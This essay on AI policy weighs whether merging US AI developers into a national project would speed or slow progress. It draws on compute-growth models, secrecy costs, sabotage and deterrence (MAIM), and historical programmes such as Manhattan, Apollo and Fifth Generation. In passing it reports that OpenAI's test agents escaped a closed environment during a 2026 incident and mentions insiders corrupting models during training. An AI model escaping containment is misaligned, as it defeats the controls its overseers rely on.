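Faster algorithmic research speeds up overall AI progress by a smaller factor. AI 2027, by the AI Futures Project, assumes that about half of past progress came from more compute, so a fourfold speed-up in algorithmic research roughly doubles the overall pace. By the same rule, research that is 1.6 times as fast makes overall progress about 1.3 times as fast, and the gain shrinks as ideas get harder to find.

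A merger's effect on the date of automation can therefore be expressed in months. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, and that training compute quadruples, the low end of the growth they report. Suppose also that a given rise in research effort eventually improves algorithms by the same factor. The 2.5-fold jump in training compute then brings automation forward by 4.4 months. Faster research adds between nothing, if compute is plentiful, and another 4.4 months, if compute is the only bottleneck. With a weight of 0.5, the total is 6.6 months, though the gain from faster research takes time to arrive.

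### How far published dates move with compute

Published comparisons mostly test slower growth in compute. When the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 model, its projected date (using median parameters) for an AI that outperforms a company's best programmers moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group attributes about one year of this delay to slower projected growth in the leading project's compute and staff. It attributes another year to counting experiment compute as an input to research, which the old model left out, and two years to less optimistic assumptions about how much early AI systems speed up research.

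These shifts are smaller than the four-year delay that Whitfill and colleagues found for AI that completes month-long tasks. Their model ties software progress to chips, whereas in the AI Futures Project's model AI labour can make up for part of the loss.

METR's simpler model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and ever more slowly after that, and in the median run AI automates 99 percent of AI research in 2032. Changing the weight on compute hardly moves that date, because compute and automated labour are both growing fast. The rate at which ideas get harder to find matters more, but even a pessimistic value moves the date only to 2034. METR did not test a sudden rise in compute, so the result does not show that a state project would have no effect.

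### Arrival and speed afterwards

A jump in compute saves the most time when AI would otherwise have progressed slowly. If software progress accelerates by itself once AI does the research, progress is slower before automation. A merger that pools compute in that earlier period could bring automation forward by about 4 to 9 months, while the same merger a year into the acceleration might save only days.

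Suppose the first doubling of AI's contribution to research after full automation takes two months. If each doubling takes 70 percent as long as the one before, as the AI Futures Project assumed in AI 2027, ten doublings take about six and a half months. If each takes 20 percent longer, as in the median case of its newer model when only taste improves, they take more than four years. Now suppose that a government adds enough compute to skip one doubling:

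| Doublings | Total time for ten | Saved by skipping the first | Saved by skipping the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes 70% as long as the last | 6.5 months | 2 months | 2 to 3 days |
| Each takes 20% longer than the last | 52 months | 2 months | 10 months |

The example leaves out the lasting effect of extra chips on research speed. Including it would increase the savings, especially where labour cannot replace experiments. In that case, a state's compute would affect the speed of takeoff more than when it starts. It would matter most in the simulations where the acceleration fades, because a government could restart progress by taking compute from rivals or other uses, while a private company would have to wait for its suppliers.

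A merger that comes too early would lose this second benefit, because at Dean's growth rates the merger's advantage in chips lasts only a little over two years. If automation arrived three years after the merger, the project would enter takeoff with no more chips than the leading company would have had without the merger.

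## Why a state project could slow AI progress

A merger gives a national project one large gain, while secrecy rules, slow decisions and attacks by rivals could cost it some speed every year. Suppose that pooling compute puts the project H years ahead of where the leading company would have been, that the reorganisation costs D years of progress, and that the project then advances more slowly than the company would have by a fraction f. After T years, the project is still ahead if

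**H > D + f × T.**

Pooling the compute of the five largest American developers would be worth about 0.9 years of AI progress. If the reorganisation took four months and the project then ran 10 percent slower than the separate developers would have, it would stay ahead of where they would have been for almost six years. If it ran 30 percent slower, it would lose that lead in less than two. Nobody has measured the delay or the slowdown for AI, and the arguments against a state project are mostly reasons to think that both would be large.

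### Secrecy and security

Jeremie and Edouard Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*. They want the government to protect AI development far better, but their findings suggest this would take time. A secure project would need a new data center with security designed in from the start. Moving the supply chains for critical parts out of China would take years, and some security measures need research that would take months or years.

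Staffing is a harder problem. The US government normally gives security clearances only to citizens, and a top-secret clearance took about eight months on average in 2024. The Harrises report that a large fraction of researchers at leading American developers are Chinese nationals. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of the top AI researchers working in the United States in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. Many of them have since become US citizens, so a project would probably have to exclude a smaller share.

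Even losing that many people might not cancel the gain from a merger. If labour and compute contribute equally to research, a project with 2.5 times the compute and 38 percent fewer researchers would still work about 1.2 times as fast as before. Losing 60 percent of its researchers would cancel the gain. This calculation treats all researchers as equally useful, but a few exceptional ones may matter far more than the rest.

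Secrecy can also slow the people who stay. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each worker to know only what the job required. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that this policy had delayed the bomb by 18 months, though he was hardly a neutral source, having fought Groves for years.

Richard Rhodes describes a better-documented case in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). The physicist Philip Abelson was enriching uranium for the Navy, which President Roosevelt had shut out of the project. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, learned only in spring 1944 how well Abelson's method worked, and saw that the uranium it enriched could feed the plants at Oak Ridge. Groves later called the oversight one of his greatest regrets. Compartmentalization was only part of the cause, because the Army's advisers had already examined the method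 and rejected it.

At Los Alamos, by contrast, Oppenheimer held a weekly meeting, reluctantly allowed by Groves, where scientists could discuss the whole problem. By Richard Feynman's account, a group of technicians there went from solving three problems in nine months to nine in three months after he got permission to tell them what their calculations were for, though they had also found a better way to schedule the work. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* credits the Army with building and guarding the secret cities where such scientists could work. An AI project could copy this arrangement by strictly controlling access to its sites while placing few restrictions on the people inside. But one insider could then give away a great deal, as the Los Alamos physicist Klaus Fuchs did to the Soviet Union.

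The AI Futures Project assumes that one security measure, closing many of a data center's fast outside connections, would slow progress relatively little. Early in the AI 2027 scenario, though, managers mostly block security measures that would slow research. A former OpenAI researcher quoted by the Harrises suspects that real executives make the same choice, because a company that tightened security alone would fall behind.

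In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects the US government to restrict access to advanced AI whether or not it takes over development. If he is right, private developers would face some of the same restrictions as a national project without gaining any compute. A fair comparison would therefore set a national project against companies that also face stricter rules.

### One project instead of several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that a single project might move slowly because it would probably be more bureaucratic and because having fewer projects could reduce innovation. It does not estimate either effect and calls the net effect on the speed of US AI development unclear. Its main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power.

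According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that nationalization would make the United States lose the AI race, because private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China. This shows that companies are good at building AI, but not how a state project would perform, since no government has tried one on a comparable scale.

Nuclear power offers a partial test of whether a government monopoly slows progress. The US government barred private companies from owning reactors from 1946 to 1954. During that time, the Soviet Union built the first nuclear plant to supply a public grid. Britain opened a much larger one in 1956, more than a year before the first full-scale American plant. The monopoly may have held the United States back, but cheap coal and oil also made nuclear power less urgent there than in Britain.

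Some competition would remain under a single project, because its teams could compete with one another and it would still face China. Forethought also suggests a narrower design in which the project does only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then shares models slightly behind its best with companies that adapt and sell them. The companies would still have reason to please customers, but they could not try out a new approach that needed its own large training run.

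### Sabotage and retaliation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that rivals would not let an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence finish. Their argument has four premises:

- A country with vastly better AI would threaten its rivals' survival, whether it controlled the AI or lost control of it.
- Rivals would notice the project, because satellites can see a giant data center and spies can read its staff's messages.
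- Rivals could disable it. Insiders could corrupt a model during training, hackers could attack cooling systems or power plants, and missiles could destroy the buildings.
- The project could not protect itself in time. An underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the project's total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and expect it to postpone superintelligence.

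Critics doubt that the standoff would be stable. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, argues that the proposal must change to meet the conditions for deterrence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says deterrence requires that each side can see what the other is building and can sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

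Sabotage has also delayed past programmes less than its planners hoped. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's roughly 9,000 uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced them within months. An attack that stopped an AI project for 11 months would cancel the gain from merging five companies, but a delay of a few weeks would not.

Rivals could also attack private companies. The Harrises consider it a real possibility that China would steal a leading American developer's work just before the developer succeeded, and then sabotage it. Such attacks would make a national project slower than private companies only if they were more frequent or more effective against it. Forethought expects a single project to provoke more serious and possibly earlier attacks, although the government could also defend it better.

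Katzke and Futerman (2024) give a similar warning in *The Manhattan Trap*, starting from the assumptions behind the case for racing. These are that the first country with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand this and put their survival first. If so, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence, especially if superintelligence could disable the rival's nuclear weapons. It might attack data centers and chip factories before the project finished, gambling that the war would stay limited.

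Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose a country values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, both racing at 2 and holding back alone at 1. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 4p + (1 − p) and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above one half. A visible American project would lower p for China, while inspections could raise it for both countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

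Hendrycks and colleagues reject voluntary moratoriums because armed forces want the capabilities that a moratorium would ban, and because each side would suspect the other of cheating if neither could verify compliance. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That is doubtful as long as companies train commercial models on the same chips and in the same data centers that such a project would use.

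The warning also depends on AI producing a sudden military leap. If AI improved armies gradually, other countries could keep up and would have less reason to attack. The United States would also have less reason to race, though it might still mobilize for economic reasons.

Rivals could respond without attacking the project. China might merge its own companies, which would narrow the American lead without slowing American progress. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which Forethought gives as an example of a countermeasure, would slow American progress by cutting off new chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

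### A government that chooses to pause

State control would also let officials deliberately slow AI progress. The joint committee does so in the slowdown ending of AI 2027, and the forced merger makes up for the lost time.

A project with a larger lead has less to lose by pausing, as Forethought points out. If a merger that pooled compute put a project 11 months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, the project could stop for most of a year and lose only that gain. But if leaders had justified the project as a way to beat China, they might find it politically harder to stop.

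Some people see fewer attempts to build AGI as a reason to centralize. In an online discussion, *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, one commenter compares each project to a draw from an urn in which some of the balls are catastrophic, so fewer projects mean fewer chances of drawing one. One reply is that a single careful company could prove that a safe method works, and that having several companies makes a careful one more likely.

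A government can cut off access to AI models without owning the developer. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, and public access to one returned 18 days later (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). A longer-lasting order could disrupt research, because foreign staff would lose the tools they use to write code and run experiments.

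### The record of state technology programmes

Supporters of a national project most often cite the Manhattan Project. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that such nuclear analogies mislead AI policy. The armed forces keep nuclear warheads in their custody, and an elected president who can be impeached decides whether to launch them. AI companies earn money by spreading their products widely, and executives who answer to investors decide when to release models. Gibbons uses the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's test agents escaped a closed environment, to argue that controlling AI is much harder than guarding warheads. She wants oversight and rules for every developer.

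A government that guarded AI like warheads would lose the customers who pay for much of the industry's compute, which could slow progress. If it let companies keep selling the models, it would give up much of the security that justified the takeover.

The bomb project also had no commercial competitor because the government started and ran the work, as Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) adds that AI has no clear endpoint like a bomb or a Moon landing.

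Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government attempt to lead in AI, is the closest precedent. The trade ministry started it in 1982 and spent about 54 billion yen (roughly $400 million) over ten years. Researchers on loan from the big electronics companies built computers with many processors to run logic programs, which draw conclusions from stated facts and rules. The machines worked, but ordinary computers had improved so quickly that few customers wanted specialized ones. The project also alarmed Britain, which launched the Alvey programme, and the United States, which started the Strategic Computing Initiative and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade. Those reactions support Forethought's concern that one country's project would speed up its rivals.

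Sematech, the American chip consortium, originally planned to develop manufacturing methods that its members could share. The members were reluctant to reveal their best techniques to competitors, so it turned to helping their equipment suppliers. American chip makers regained the largest share of the world market in the early 1990s, but it is uncertain how much Sematech contributed, because Intel had moved into more profitable processors and Japan's economy had weakened.

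Apollo's goal was easy to check because it was to land a person on the Moon and return them safely before 1970. NASA sent about 90 percent of its money to outside companies and universities. It saved time by launching the complete Saturn V rocket on its first flight instead of testing one stage at a time. After a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA flew no crew for 21 months but still met the deadline. NASA was much slower without that urgency. Congress wanted its next giant rocket, the Space Launch System, ready by the end of 2016, but it first flew in November 2022.

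Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid vaccine programme of 2020, backed six vaccines based on three technologies. It left development to the companies and paid them to manufacture doses before trials had ended. Regulators authorized two of the vaccines within about seven months of the programme's launch and a third two months later. The other three won American authorization much later or not at all, so a government that had backed only one vaccine might have chosen badly.

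| Programme | Clear end point | Approaches it backed | Private competition outside it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes | Several ways of making bomb material | None | Bomb in about three years |
| Apollo | Yes | One flight plan from 1962 | None | Landing in July 1969 |
| Fifth Generation | No | One kind of computer | Strong and fast | Working machines, few buyers |
| Sematech | Partly | Members kept their own designs | Strong | Industry recovered, credit disputed |
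| Operation Warp Speed | Yes | Six vaccines | Some | Two vaccines in seven months |

The three clear successes had a recognizable end point, and the government paid for risks that companies would not have taken alone as quickly. The Fifth Generation project had neither advantage, and it kept to one technical path for a decade while private industry improved every year. Five famous programmes are a small and uneven sample, but AI in 2026 resembles the computer industry of the 1980s more than the physics of 1942, because private companies are already moving fast and nobody agrees on when the work will be finished.

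### When a national project would be faster

A national project is most likely to beat private competitors when its goal is near. With H at 0.9 years and D at four months, a project with a two-year goal beats a private leader as long as it runs less than about 28 percent slower. For a six-year goal, that limit falls to less than 10 percent.

Slower growth in compute alone could use up that margin. If the merged project's compute grew threefold a year when the leading company's would have grown fourfold, f would be about 0.2 before counting any slowdown from bureaucracy or secrecy, and the project would stay ahead for just under three years.

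The project would also gain more if the leading companies were similar in size, a shortage of chips was delaying experiments, and a milestone such as automated AI research was near. It would need to start on existing sites, keep most of the companies' staff and managers, and fund several teams. A war that cut off new chips would greatly strengthen the case for pooling.

Private competition would probably be faster than a state project if one company already held most of the compute, or if the goal was many years away or kept changing. It would probably also be faster if the government insisted on new secure data centers before starting, excluded foreign researchers or committed to one design. Even a well-run project would probably lose its advantage if it provoked a blockade of Taiwan that would not otherwise have happened, because the project would then have caused the chip shortage that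 made pooling compute so valuable.
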